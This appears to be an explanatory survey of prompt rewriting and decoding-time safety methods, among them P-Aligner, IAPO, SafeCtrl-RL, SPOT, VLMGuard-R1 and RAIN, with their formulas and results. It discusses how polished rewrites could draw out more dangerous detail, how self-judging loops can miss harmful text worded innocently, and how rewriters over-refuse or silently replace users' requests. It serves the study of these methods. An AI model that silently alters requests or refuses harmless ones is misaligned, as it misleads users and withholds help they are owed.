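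These gains are large, but the first column gives a reason for caution. Without rewriting, Gemma-2-SimPO, an open model trained on preference data, beat GPT-4o in 62% of comparisons, while GPT-4-turbo did so in under 8%. GPT-4-turbo is hardly that much weaker, so the judge was probably rewarding a style of answer that preference training encourages. One published example fits this explanation. When asked who was the lead singer of Aerosmith, Gemma-2-SimPO gave the name in one sentence. BPO left the prompt unchanged, but P-Aligner turned it into a polite request for "information on the lead vocalist of the renowned American rock band Aerosmith", and the answer grew to include his stage presence and vocal range, which the user had not asked about.

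Song and colleagues also varied the rewriter's training data. When they used the best and worst rewrites from trees cut off after two steps, GPT-4-turbo's average win rate was 23%, about the same as with BPO. It rose to 52% with 11 steps and 58% with 20, so the improvement over BPO seems to depend on making several edits in succession. Choosing the highest-scoring rewrite matters less, because a rewriter trained towards randomly chosen rewrites still reached 49%.

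Running the search afresh for each user's prompt gave results close to P-Aligner's, and which method did better depended on the test set. With GPT-4-turbo, a search using GPT-4 as the rewriter was 5 points ahead of P-Aligner on Vicuna Eval, but P-Aligner was ahead on Dolly Eval. P-Aligner, the trained rewriter, therefore keeps most of the benefit of searching in a small fraction of the time.

Running P-Aligner repeatedly on its own output brought no consistent gain, whereas BPO improved over several rounds. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) reports a similar limit for a model trained to write prompts for whole tasks. When the model revised its own prompts, scores rose by no more than 3 points on any of the three benchmarks. The same was true of two leading commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. A rewriter that has already learned from a thorough search may gain little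 from a second pass.

### The best prompt for one answer may not be the best for many

P-Aligner's reward is an average over answers, which suits a system that generates one answer per request. With best-of-N sampling, an operator generates several answers and returns only the best. Mahmud and colleagues found that the choice of prompt should change in that case. Their method, Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization (IAPO), chooses the prompt and the number of answers together. It selects from a fixed list of instructions for the task and does not rewrite each request.

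Their worked example compares two prompts on two questions using majority voting, in which a model answers each question several times and the most common answer becomes its final one. With prompt 1, the model answers the first question correctly 40% of the time and the second 90%. With prompt 2, it answers each correctly 62% of the time.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy with one answer | 65% | 62% |
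| Average accuracy with a vote of ten | 63% | 77% |

Voting makes an answer that is already more likely than not even more likely to be chosen. It raises prompt 2's accuracy on both questions from 62% to about 77%. With prompt 1, it raises accuracy from 90% to nearly 100% on one question but lowers it from 40% to about 27% on the other, because most votes on that question are wrong. Anyone who compared the prompts on single answers would choose prompt 1 and then lose accuracy by adding votes.

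Best-of-N sampling can similarly reverse a ranking. In another invented example, one prompt gives every request a 10% chance of a harmful answer, while another always produces harmful answers on 5% of requests and never on the rest. With a single answer per request, the second prompt is safer, with a failure rate of 5% rather than 10%. If the system generates four answers and a perfect judge keeps the safest, the first prompt fails only when all four are harmful, which happens once in 10,000 requests. The second still fails on 5% of requests, because every answer to those requests is harmful.

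IAPO scores each combination of prompt and N according to what the user cares about. For best-of-N sampling with two aims, the score for one request is

U = maxᵢ [ w₁ · helpfulness(yᵢ) + w₂ · harmlessness(yᵢ) ] − w₃ · (cost of all N answers)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect the user's priorities, including how much to spend. A tight budget means a large w₃, which favours a prompt that does well in one or two attempts.

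Testing every combination separately would take a lot of computation, because 20 prompts and up to 32 answers give 640 combinations for each set of weights. In each round, Mahmud and colleagues' algorithm, Prompt Scaling via Sequential Trimming, samples answers, estimates the average score of every remaining combination, and discards the worse half for each set of weights. It also reuses its samples. It can treat 32 answers to one request as one trial of N = 32, four trials of N = 8 or 32 trials of N = 1, and it can score the same answers again under other weights.

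Tests of IAPO used Llama-3.3-70B on mathematics, common-sense questions, summarisation and a dataset of helpful and harmless replies, plus two artificial tasks. IAPO did up to 50% better than methods that chose only the prompt. This comparison favours IAPO because one of those methods could use only a single answer and the other used a random number of answers. A more informative comparison is with a two-stage method that first chose the best prompt for a single answer and then the best number of answers (N) for that prompt. IAPO outperformed this method by up to 25%, although the two were close on the common-sense questions. On the helpful and harmless replies, which of two prompts was better depended on N and on how much weight the user gave to helpfulness.

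### No better than the best single rewrite

However a rewriter finds its prompts, the frozen model still writes the answers, and this puts a ceiling on what rewriting can do. Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, write the probability that the whole system gives answer y to prompt x as

p(y | x) = Σₓ′ ρ(x′ | x) · p₀(y | x′)

Here ρ(x′ | x) is the probability that the rewriter turns x into x′, and p₀ is the frozen model. The system's answer distribution is therefore a mixture of the frozen model's answer distributions for each rewrite x′, weighted by ρ(x′ | x).

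Let R(x, x′) be the average reward of the frozen model's answers to x′, judged as replies to x. The expected reward of the system is then

J(x) = Σₓ′ ρ(x′ | x) · R(x, x′) ≤ maxₓ′ R(x, x′)

The inequality holds because the proportions add up to one, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest value. Suppose a request has three possible rewrites, and the frozen model answers them harmfully 30%, 10% and 4% of the time. A rewriter that chooses them with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% gives a harm rate of 6 + 3 + 2 = 11%. Always choosing the third gives 4%, which is the lowest rate any mixture of the three can reach, so the rewriter needs a fourth rewrite to do better.

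The best rewrite can differ between requests, so a rewriter could beat any fixed instruction without exceeding this ceiling. The ceiling can also be very high if the reward measures only harm. For example, a rewriter that turned every dangerous request into a question about the weather would bring harm close to zero but would be useless. The ceiling is informative only when the reward also measures whether the answer serves the original request.

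A rewrite can also contain ideas that the frozen model would not have produced. In *EXECTUNE*, Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7B model to write a strategy for each problem, then gave the problem and strategy to a frozen Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same mixture formula applies, with strategies in place of rewrites. Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 70.9% to 93.6%, but only to 73.5% when the strategy writer was untrained. Haiku could therefore do much better than its ordinary answers suggested, but only with strategies it could follow. Lingam and colleagues penalised strategies that contained the final answer. Without such a rule, a capable enough rewriter could solve the problem itself and have the frozen model copy the answer.

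The ceiling also assumes that the system returns the first answer it generates, and the system can do better by choosing among several. If it answered each of the three rewrites once and a perfect judge kept the safest answer, the returned answer would be harmful only when all three were. That would happen 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.12% of the time, assuming the answers fail independently. Under the same assumptions, generating three answers to the best rewrite would lower the rate to 0.04³ = 0.0064%. The improvement beyond 4% comes from the judge, so it depends on how often the judge recognises harm.

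### How far behind fine-tuning rewriting can be

Fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights further, is less constrained than prompt rewriting because it can make any particular answer more probable without a prompt that elicits it. Trivedi and colleagues asked how much reward an operator gives up by training a rewriter instead.

They start from an existing rewriter ρ₀ and train it to earn a high reward without moving too far from ρ₀. The best possible rewriter under this objective is

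ρ*(x′ | x) = ρ₀(x′ | x) · exp( R(x, x′) / λ ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The constant λ controls how strongly the training resists change. A large λ leaves the rewriter almost as it was, while a small one concentrates it on the rewrites with the highest reward. For this ideal rewriter, they prove that

J(fine-tuned) − J(rewriter) ≤ r_max · D₁ + r_max · D₂ − λ · K

D₁ is the average distance between the fine-tuned model's answers and the frozen model's answers to the same prompts. D₂ is the distance between the frozen model's answers to the original prompts and its answers to ρ₀'s rewrites. Both are total variation distances, which range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. K measures the difference between the ideal rewriter and ρ₀ as a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

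The proof, which appears in the full version of *Align-Pro* (2025), splits the gap into three parts. Going from the fine-tuned model to the frozen one loses at most r_max · D₁. Passing the prompts through ρ₀ loses at most another r_max · D₂. Replacing ρ₀ with the ideal rewriter then gains at least λ · K, because otherwise ρ₀ would meet the training objective better than the optimal rewriter. For example, with r_max = 1, D₁ = 0.3, D₂ = 0.2 and λ · K = 0.06, fine-tuning could be at most 0.44 better.

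The result needs strong assumptions. Rewards must lie between 0 and r_max, and the rewriter must be exactly optimal for the true reward. In practice, nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible rewrite, and people use a learned reward model in place of the true reward. Trivedi and colleagues trained their own rewriters with PPO, which only approximates the optimum.

Even with those assumptions, the bound can be loose. Suppose ρ₀ chooses equally between two rewrites with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the ideal rewriter chooses the better one 98% of the time, which raises the average reward from 0.70 to 0.89. The gain is 0.19, but λ · K is only about 0.06. As λ approaches zero, the chance of choosing the better rewrite approaches 100%, but λ · K approaches zero, so the bound is loosest when the gain is largest.

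Trivedi and colleagues infer from the formula that a moderate departure from ρ₀ may be enough to match fine-tuning. The bound allows this, but an operator cannot choose K freely, because λ and the rewards determine it. They also acknowledge that they have no lower bound, so the theorem does not prove that fine-tuning is better. The fine-tuned model in the comparison must stay close to the frozen one, and a very good rewriter could in principle beat it.

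Their experiments were small. They trained two rewriters, tested each with two frozen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and compared 100 answers on each of three datasets. GPT-4 preferred the answers to rewritten prompts in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the other was a tie. The average win-rate margin was about 30 points. According to a reward model, rewriting recovered part of the advantage of fine-tuning. Some rewrites were odd. One rewriter turned a question about misunderstandings of the 2008 financial crisis into a long paragraph that mentioned "training another language model", apparently because it had copied part of its own instructions. GPT-4 still scored the resulting answer higher than the answer to the original question, 8 against 7.5.

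### Limits on finding the best prompt

Even if a much better prompt exists, finding it can be very hard. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that deciding whether any prompt brings a model's error below a given level is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient general method for it. This holds even when the task is a single question and its desired answer, which is close to what a rewriter faces with each request. The theorem concerns the hardest cases, so a search like P-Aligner's may still often find good prompts, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

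Yu and colleagues also prove that no model with fixed weights can solve every task through prompts of limited length. Prompts much shorter than the task usually help little, and much longer ones can lead the model to give the same answer to different questions. Yu and colleagues say their proof does not conflict with *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which proves that there is a single model that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. Qiu and colleagues constructed that model for the purpose, and nobody has shown that an ordinary language model has the same property.

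Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, find a similar limit using a different argument. They treat a trained model as a predictor that has learned a range of possible tasks and uses the prompt to infer the current one. On this account, prompting works well for some new tasks, but others require changing the weights.

### Do larger and newer models gain less?

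How much rewriting can help depends on the frozen model, so the benefit should change as models improve. On a sentiment task, Zhou and colleagues found that the gains from rewriting halved between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5 and almost vanished with DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose only from 56.0% to 56.6%, or three more correct classifications among 500 test reviews.

One possible reason is that the rewritten prompts added information that Zhou and colleagues think the larger models could work out for themselves. In a task of sorting news by topic, the best prompts for the smaller models mentioned that the text was a "news article", which the original prompt had not said. Most of the other edits swapped one word for another, such as "determine" for "identify", and made little difference to a large model. Zhou and colleagues did not test any reasoning models, which write out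 intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek V3 also differs from Qwen in much more than size.

Other experiments with Qwen models do not show the same decline. In *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026), models followed optimised prompts to remove personal details from text while keeping it useful. A 7B model's privacy score rose from 34.3 to 90.6 on one dataset, but in general it achieved only part of the privacy gain of a 30B model. Each model also had to write its own improved prompts, which may have favoured the larger one. *CAPO* (2026) optimised prompts under a limit on answer length and found no steady trend with model size. The 7B model did best among the Qwen 2.5 models, with 81.3% accuracy and no violations of the limit.

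Results on models from 2025 and 2026 are also mixed. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) used OPRO to improve the instructions for three models on two sets of cases. GPT-5.5 rose from 52% to 57% on one set and from 61% to 67% on the other. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 37% to 45% on one and stayed near 18% on the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not improve on either. None of the gains was statistically significant, but the sets had only 40 and 49 cases, so a real improvement of several points would have been hard to detect.

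*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimisers with eight models on a larger set of 559 chess puzzles. Scores improved for some combinations of optimiser and model, stayed the same for some and got worse for others. With the original prompt, the models solved between 6% and 32% of the puzzles, so a lack of room for improvement cannot explain the failures.

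*GFlowPO* (2026) also showed a clear gain, raising GPT-4.1's average accuracy from 71.2% to 77.5% on six reasoning tasks, although the experiment excluded tasks the model already did almost perfectly. Singhal and colleagues got much larger improvements with a 9B prompt writer, which read ten of a model's attempts at a task, marked as right or wrong, and wrote one new prompt for the whole task. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy rose by about 17 points on a set of puzzles, 12 on hard reasoning problems and 41 on planning. The same prompt writer also helped models six times larger than the one it had trained with. These models were set to low reasoning effort and tested on benchmarks chosen because more reasoning helps, so the prompts may have made up for reasoning the models would otherwise have skipped.

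Size alone therefore predicts the benefit poorly. A better explanation is that a prompt helps when it supplies something the model lacks and can use, such as a missing fact about the task or a method for solving it. For open-ended requests, the prompt can supply a fuller idea of what to cover, which may explain P-Aligner's large gains on GPT-4-turbo.

The choice of model to write the prompts also matters. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) compared three models on a benchmark that scores both privacy and answer quality. When the prompt writer saw only a combined score for each attempt, GPT-4.1 Mini's prompts reached 84.2%, GPT-5's 85.3% and Claude Opus 4.6's 93.3%. Training can make up for a model's smaller size. Singhal and colleagues' 9B writer produced better prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on the puzzles and the hard reasoning problems, though Opus 5 remained well ahead on planning.

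A prompt tuned to one model can also fail on another. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of grammatical error correction, a prompt optimised for Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 55.2 to 58.2. But a prompt optimised for Gemini cut the score of the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 50.7 to 23.6, because the model then missed most of the errors. P-Aligner learned from the answers of one 8B model and still worked well with GPT-4-turbo, so rewrites of individual requests may transfer more easily than long task instructions. An operator who changes the target model would still need to retest the rewriter.

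## Does rewriting make answers safer, or mainly more helpful?

The gains reported for BPO and P-Aligner are mostly in how highly a judge model rates the answers. Whether the answers also become less harmful depends on what the rewriter does to a risky prompt. Given the invented request "how do i get on my neighbours wifi", a rewriter can add an instruction to decline if the answer would help someone break the law. It can replace the request with a harmless one, such as how to secure a home network. Or it can just make the request clearer and more polite: "Could you please explain, step by step, how to connect to a neighbour's Wi-Fi network, and which tools I would need?"

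Adding a caution to a prompt should make a refusal more likely, and replacing the prompt removes the harmful question. Making a prompt clearer or more polite has no obvious safety benefit and may make the answer less safe.

### When a clearer prompt could do harm

Detail is often what makes a harmful answer dangerous. A vague request tends to get a vague answer, which is of little use to anyone, but a rewriter can add requests for the steps, tools and examples that matter to someone with bad intentions. Polite, professional wording may also make a dangerous request look more like the harmless ones that the target model learned to answer. However, plain wording may make a dangerous request easier for the model to recognise and refuse.

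Settling this requires a test, such as applying only the clarity and politeness edits to a set of harmful requests and counting the harmful answers. The BPO and P-Aligner papers don't report such a test or include a benchmark of harmful requests. Some of P-Aligner's training prompts concerned harm, but all five of its test sets measure general quality.

Some indirect evidence comes from Orme, Yu and Tan (2026), in *SafeCtrl-RL*, who ran five general-purpose prompt optimisers on 600 harmful prompts. They used four small models, two of which had been deliberately "uncensored". Gemini 2.0 Flash rated each answer for quality, q, and for safety, s, both between 0 and 1, and the two ratings were combined as

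score = q⁶ × s⁴

| What changed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.305 |
| General prompt optimisers, including OPRO | 0.167 to 0.342 |
| A one-line reminder to behave well | 0.407 |
| A fixed instruction to revise the first answer | 0.454 |
| Repeated revision, best fixed strategy | 0.807 |
| Repeated revision, strategy chosen by SafeCtrl-RL | 0.818 |

Four of the five optimisers lowered the score and the fifth, OPRO, barely raised it, so general prompt improvement didn't help on harmful requests. The lower scores may reflect worse text rather than more harmful answers, because poor quality lowers the score more than poor safety does. A perfectly safe answer with a quality of 0.6 scores 0.05, while a perfect-quality answer with a safety of 0.6 scores 0.13. The published averages don't separate the two ratings.

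### Revising until an evaluator approves

SafeCtrl-RL works in a loop. The target model answers, and the evaluator rates the answer. If the rating is too low, another model revises the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message) and the target model tries again. SafeCtrl-RL has eleven methods for preparing a revision, which differ mainly in how much of the earlier attempts the revising model receives. One method passes on the full history, another only a summary, and another the best, worst and most recent attempts. A small trained network picks the method for each revision, using 36 numbers that describe the request and the progress so far.

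The high powers in the formula exaggerate differences near the top of the scale, so the rise from 0.305 to 0.818 could reflect a small improvement in ratings. An answer rated 0.89 for both quality and safety scores about 0.31, and one rated 0.98 for both scores about 0.82. The rise could also come from a little over half of the answers going from a score near 0 to a score near 1, with the rest unchanged. Nearly all of the gain comes from the loop rather than the trained network, since always passing on the full history scored 0.807.

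Gemini, the evaluator, both decides when the loop stops and gives the final score, so anything it misses, such as a dangerous instruction in harmless-looking language, passes both times. Orme and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one evaluator and that their results may not carry over to well-aligned models. They present the method as a safeguard for dialogue but leave multi-turn conversations to future work. They also didn't test harmless requests, so their results don't measure how often the loop would make a good answer worse.

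Some of the reported improvement persists after the safeguard is removed. On one model, the score rose from 0.193 to 0.910 with the safeguard and fell back to 0.676 without it. But the model's weights were unchanged, and in this test it was still given its own best answer to the same request as an example, along with an instruction to keep to that standard.

### Changing the input without changing the words

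Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, leave the prompt's wording unchanged and instead modify its embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model looks up for each token before processing it. Their method makes small changes to these numbers until OpenAI's moderation service rates the answer as safe. The service scores text from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm, and the method aims to lower the highest of these scores, Φ.

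The service reveals only scores, so the method has to find a useful direction by trial. It adds random noise to the embeddings several times, generates an answer each time, and compares the scores:

g = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X) ] / μ · Uᵢ

X stands for the prompt's embeddings, Uᵢ is one random change, μ sets its size, and N is the number of trials. Suppose the original answer scores 0.6, one random change lowers the score to 0.4, and another raises it to 0.7. The next version of X then moves towards the first change and away from the second. The procedure stops once the score falls below 0.1, usually after one or two moves. The changes were so small that the nearest real token to each altered embedding was always the original one.

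On 2,000 adversarial prompts, the number of answers that the service flagged fell from 218 to 0 with Llama 3.1 8B, from 165 to 0 with Qwen3 14B, and to 0 with two other models. On 400 plainly harmful requests, it fell to 0 with all four. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, still had 59 flagged answers on the adversarial prompts, down from 278. Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that the method strengthens a model's existing safety training but can't fully replace it.

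I expect a count near zero here regardless of how safe the answers are, because the method keeps going until an answer passes the service's check, and the same service is then used to count the failures.

No second judge read the answers. Each answer was also cut off at 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, so the test would miss harmful material that came later.

The check on harmless prompts has a similar weakness. Saglam and Kalogerias ran 210 harmless but oddly framed prompts through the method and found that moderation scores didn't rise. A needless refusal would also score low, so this result is weak evidence about over-refusal. The design offers better reassurance, because the method changes nothing when an answer already scores below 0.1.

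### Cautions that fit the request

A caution can be the same for every prompt, or a rewriter can write one for each prompt. *VLMGuard-R1* (Chen, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. A prompt to these models may be dangerous only when the words and picture are taken together. In one of the paper's examples, the sentence "I want to embrace the new world" appears with a view down from a rooftop, which may suggest suicide.

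They built training data much as Cheng and colleagues did for BPO. A 38B model compared a safe and an unsafe response to the same picture and text, and identified what had led to the unsafe one by analyzing the text, the picture and their combination in turn. It then rewrote the text to remove the risk while keeping the user's intent. They trained a 7B model to produce these rewrites using about 10,000 examples. Unlike BPO's rewriter, it takes the picture as input as well as the prompt, and its rewrites typically add a safety reminder suited to the situation.

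The table averages the results over five target models. GPT-4o scored safety out of 10, and higher is better in every column.

| | Harmful request with matching picture: safety | Same: helpfulness | Text and picture risky only together: safety | Same: helpfulness | Ordinary requests: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 6.6 | 50.9 | 4.6 | 59.6 | 93.5 |
| Fixed caution | 7.8 | 28.4 | 5.0 | 57.7 | 92.3 |
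| VLMGuard-R1 | 8.3 | 66.7 | 6.5 | 58.9 | 92.9 |

Under the fixed caution, the model had to check the picture for harmful written instructions and refuse if there were any. The caution made answers to openly harmful requests safer but much less helpful, presumably because many became bare refusals. It did little for the combined risks, which a general warning about text in pictures doesn't cover. VLMGuard-R1 improved safety on both sets and also improved helpfulness on the openly harmful requests. So a rewrite can make answers both safer and more helpful, at least when the judge gives credit for a safe alternative.

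The averages don't show that, on the combined risks, helpfulness fell for three of the five models, with the largest dropping from 63.0 to 50.6. Chen and colleagues also trained the rewriter without the harmless examples, which made up only about a tenth of the data. With one 38B target model, safety rose slightly, from 8.5 to 8.8 on the requests with matching pictures, but usefulness on ordinary requests fell from 94 to 73. Without harmless examples in its training, a rewriter seems to treat every prompt as dangerous.

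### Rewriting only the risky prompts

The most direct way to protect ordinary requests is to leave them alone. Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, developed a rewriter for image generators on this principle, starting from a simple piece of mathematics. Let u(c) be the probability that the original generator produces an inappropriate image for prompt c, and let u′(c) be the same probability after some safety measure. Then

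u′(c) ≥ u(c) − TV

TV is the total variation distance between the images the generator produced before and those it produces now. If a prompt leads to an inappropriate image 40% of the time and the target is 5%, the distance has to be at least 0.35, so the output for that prompt can't become much safer while staying nearly the same. But a prompt that already meets the target needs no change, so a good method should concentrate its changes on the risky prompts. The same reasoning applies to written answers.

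SPOT looks for a rewrite that is close to the user's wording and safe enough. A language model proposes up to 16 rewrites at a time, estimates the risk of each from its text, and picks the one with the lowest

J = d + 20 × max(0, risk − 0.05)

where d measures how far the rewrite's meaning has moved from the original, as an angle between sentence embeddings. Suppose one rewrite stays close (d = 0.3) but still has an estimated risk of 0.10, while another moves further away (d = 0.9) and has a risk of 0.04. The first costs 0.3 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.3 and the second 0.9, so SPOT takes the second. The image generator then draws the picture, and a separate safety model inspects it. If the picture fails, SPOT starts again with new rewrites.

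With Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the generator, SPOT reduced the share of inappropriate images from 51% to 4% on one set of unsafe prompts, from 36% to 6% on another and from 52% to 4% on a third. SPOT approved images with a different model from the detectors that counted the inappropriate ones, which makes this result more convincing than those of SafeCtrl-RL or the embedding method. Lee and colleagues report an improvement of 14.2% to 44.4% over strong competing methods. These figures are relative, and the absolute differences can be small. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, for example, SPOT's rate on one set was 6% and the best competitor's was 7%.

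SPOT's advantage on harmless prompts is clearer. Lee and colleagues ran four rewriters on 3,000 captions of ordinary photographs and counted how many captions each left unchanged.

| Rewriter | Harmless prompts left unchanged |
|---|---|
| SPOT | 97.7% |
| VALOR | 92.4% |
| IPR | 54.9% |
| POSI | 25.9% |

POSI, a rewriter trained on unsafe prompts, altered about three quarters of these captions, although they were already safe. But photo captions are an easy test. Requests for a medical illustration, a classical nude or a war scene would be a much better test of whether SPOT can tell risky prompts from those that only look risky.

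SPOT found an acceptable picture for 96.4% of prompts. For the rest, it returns its last attempt even though the safety model rejected it. An operator could block those pictures instead. The safety model is also much stricter than the detectors used for the main results. In a check on 1,000 unsafe prompts without rewriting, it passed only 4.4% of the pictures, while the detectors pass about half of such pictures. Many of the pictures that SPOT replaces may therefore have been acceptable by the detectors' standard.

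Lee and colleagues admit that keeping a prompt's meaning can conflict with meeting the safety target when the unsafe content is the point of the request. They used only harmless captions to measure how well pictures matched the prompt, so their results don't show how much of a risky request rewriting preserves.

### How often the meaning changes

Few of these experiments checked whether the rewritten prompt still meant what the user wanted. *Personalized Pre-Decoding Alignment for Training-Free Toxicity Reduction* (Florea, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, offers some evidence by comparing rewriting the prompt with leaving it intact and adding guidance in front. The rewriting method was a simplified relative of BPO. A Mistral 7B model with no extra training rewrote each prompt to suit a profile of the kinds of offensive language that bothered the user. The added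 guidance was a safety instruction and three examples.

Florea scored answers on six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats, and measured how far each answer's scores were from those of an answer the user had rated highly.

| Target model | Method | Reduction in distance | Accuracy on knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | – | 63.6% |
| | Guidance added | 50.6% | 29.7% |
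| | Prompt rewritten | 24.4% | 36.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | – | 72.4% |
| | Guidance added | 30.9% | 70.4% |
| | Prompt rewritten | 15.6% | 42.2% |

Added guidance did about twice as well as rewriting on both models. Rewriting brought the answer closer to the user's preference for only 53% to 54% of prompts. This is weak evidence about harm in general, because the measure concerns offensive language rather than dangerous information, and an answer closer to the user's preference isn't always less toxic.

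The damage from rewriting is clearer on the multiple-choice knowledge questions, which contained nothing offensive. The rewriter still spoiled many of them. In one case, it turned a question about the functions of the left side of the brain into "Which part of the brain is primarily associated with which functions?" and paraphrased the answer options. Qwen had answered the original correctly but got the new version wrong. Guidance barely lowered Qwen's accuracy but lowered Llama's more than rewriting did, so leaving the user's words intact doesn't guarantee that accuracy is preserved.

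Rewriting an opinion can reverse its meaning. The rewriter changed "Gay people shouldn't get married" into "Marriage should be available to everyone, regardless of sexual orientation". Many people would prefer the second sentence, but someone who wanted to discuss or rebut the first would get an answer to the opposite claim. In another of Florea's examples, the rewrite kept the meaning but the answer still got worse. "Males being falsely accused of sexual harassment" became "Unjust accusations against men regarding sexual misconduct", and Llama responded with a first-person story about being accused of sexual assault. The story's toxicity scores were further from those of the user's preferred answer than the original response's scores were. Rewording a sensitive prompt can evidently affect the answer in ways that are hard to predict from the rewrite.

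### Rewriting in products

Image generators have brought prompt rewriting to many people. OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 3, published in October 2023, describes how ChatGPT rewrites a user's request before the image model receives it. The rewriting is meant to produce better pictures and enforce policy. It removes the names of public figures, describes branded objects in generic terms, and adds specific attributes to people the user didn't describe. The added attributes were partly meant to counter the model's tendency to draw a narrow range of people.

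The same system card acknowledges that such changes can alter a prompt's meaning, introduce their own biases and go against what a user wants. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none. OpenAI used the rewriting alongside refusals, blocklists and classifiers, so the system card doesn't show how much the rewriting alone improved safety.

Another example often given is Google's decision in February 2024 to pause Gemini's generation of pictures of people after it produced historically false ones. In a post that month, the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes: Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and the model had become much too cautious about harmless prompts. The episode shows that a well-meant adjustment can misfire when it applies to every request. But Raghavan didn't say that Gemini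 had altered users' prompts, so his account doesn't establish that rewriting was the cause.

### Should the user know?

An operator has some reasons to rewrite prompts without showing users. Showing each rewrite would help attackers learn which wordings get through. Most users would also soon stop reading the rewrites, particularly if nearly all of them only fixed the grammar or asked for more detail. Chat products already put hidden instructions in front of every conversation, so adding a caution is hardly a new kind of interference, and it leaves the user's question in place for the model to answer.

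These reasons are much weaker when the rewriter replaces the request. After a refusal, people at least know that they didn't get what they asked for. After a silent replacement, the owner who has lost the only key to an old car gets advice on steering locks and may conclude that the model is stupid or that no better answer exists. If the rewriter has misunderstood a harmless question, the user has no chance to correct it. Operators also have a commercial incentive to replace requests silently, since Pasch's results suggest that users dislike refusals.

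Hidden rewriting also causes problems for outsiders. For example, a researcher testing a product for political bias can't tell whether a slanted answer comes from the model or from a rewriter that reversed the question. Changes to embeddings would be even harder to disclose, because there is no altered text to show.

OpenAI's API for DALL-E 3 returned the revised prompt along with the picture, so developers could see what had changed. A chat product could disclose less, telling users about a rewrite only when it changes what is being asked, with a line such as "I answered a question about car security instead." An attacker would learn little from this that the answer doesn't already reveal, and other users could rephrase their question.

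## How does a model rewind and replace its own unsafe text?

A prompt rewriter changes the prompt before the target model starts to answer, while RAIN works on the answer as the model writes it. Li and colleagues released RAIN in September 2023 and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### A tree of possible continuations

RAIN searches a tree whose root is the text written so far. The model samples several short runs of tokens that could come next, and each becomes a branch that can have branches of its own. A path from the root is therefore one way the answer could continue. P-Aligner also searches a tree, but its nodes are complete prompts rather than fragments of an answer.

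RAIN keeps four records for each branch:

- the probability p that the model gave to this run of tokens
- the value v, which is the average verdict so far on texts that begin this way
- the number of visits n
- an embedding of the text's meaning, which RAIN uses to compare branches

Two loops use these records. The inner loop explores, and a single pass through it has five steps:

1. Starting at the root, RAIN chooses a branch, then a branch of that branch, until it reaches one that has no continuations yet.
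2. The model judges the whole text up to that point.
3. RAIN updates the value and visit count of every branch on the path.
4. The model samples several continuations, and RAIN attaches them to the end of the path.
5. RAIN rewinds to the root but keeps the tree and all its records.

After several passes, the outer loop permanently adds one branch to the answer. The inner loop then restarts from the longer text, and the process repeats until the model produces the token that ends an answer.

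RAIN therefore never rewinds past the last branch it committed to. If it commits to a bad opening, it can only try to improve the rest of the answer. The inner loop reduces this risk by checking how the answer might continue from an opening before committing to it.

### The question the model answers about its own text

To judge a text, the model receives the conversation with an instruction that begins "Determine if the assistant's response is harmful." It then chooses between options A and B, one describing the response as harmless and the other as harmful. An answer of harmless scores +1, and an answer of harmful scores −1.

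Language models sometimes favour one label regardless of what it stands for. RAIN therefore prompts the model with the question twice, swapping the labels the second time, and averages the scores. A model that always picks A scores +1 once and −1 once, which averages to 0 and has no effect on the search. A model that picks "harmful" both times averages −1. The swap does not correct a bias towards "harmless", because that bias produces the same answer under either labelling.

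Many of these verdicts concern unfinished text, and a fragment like "Robbing is" is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. The search therefore values a fragment by its continuations, and this value becomes more informative as the search goes deeper. In an example from Li and colleagues, the value of "Robbing is" is the average score of two continuations, "Robbing is illegal" and "Robbing is a serious offense".

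### Choosing which branch to explore

At each fork, RAIN takes the branch with the highest

v + c · u, where u = p × √(total visits to all branches at this fork) / (1 + visits to this branch)

As in P-Aligner's search, the first term favours branches that have scored well, the second favours those rarely visited, and the constant c, which Li and colleagues set to 2, controls the balance between them. The formula is a variant of PUCT.

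Take the request "how do i get on my neighbours wifi" again, and suppose that the model proposes two openings. Branch A, "Download a tool that", has a probability of 0.6. Branch B, "You could ask your", has a probability of 0.3. Before the first pass nobody has visited either branch, so both scores are zero and RAIN simply takes the more probable one, A. The model judges it harmful, which gives A a value of −1 and one visit. The scores are now

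A: −1 + 2 × 0.6 × √1 / 2 = −0.4

B: 0 + 2 × 0.3 × √1 / 1 = 0.6

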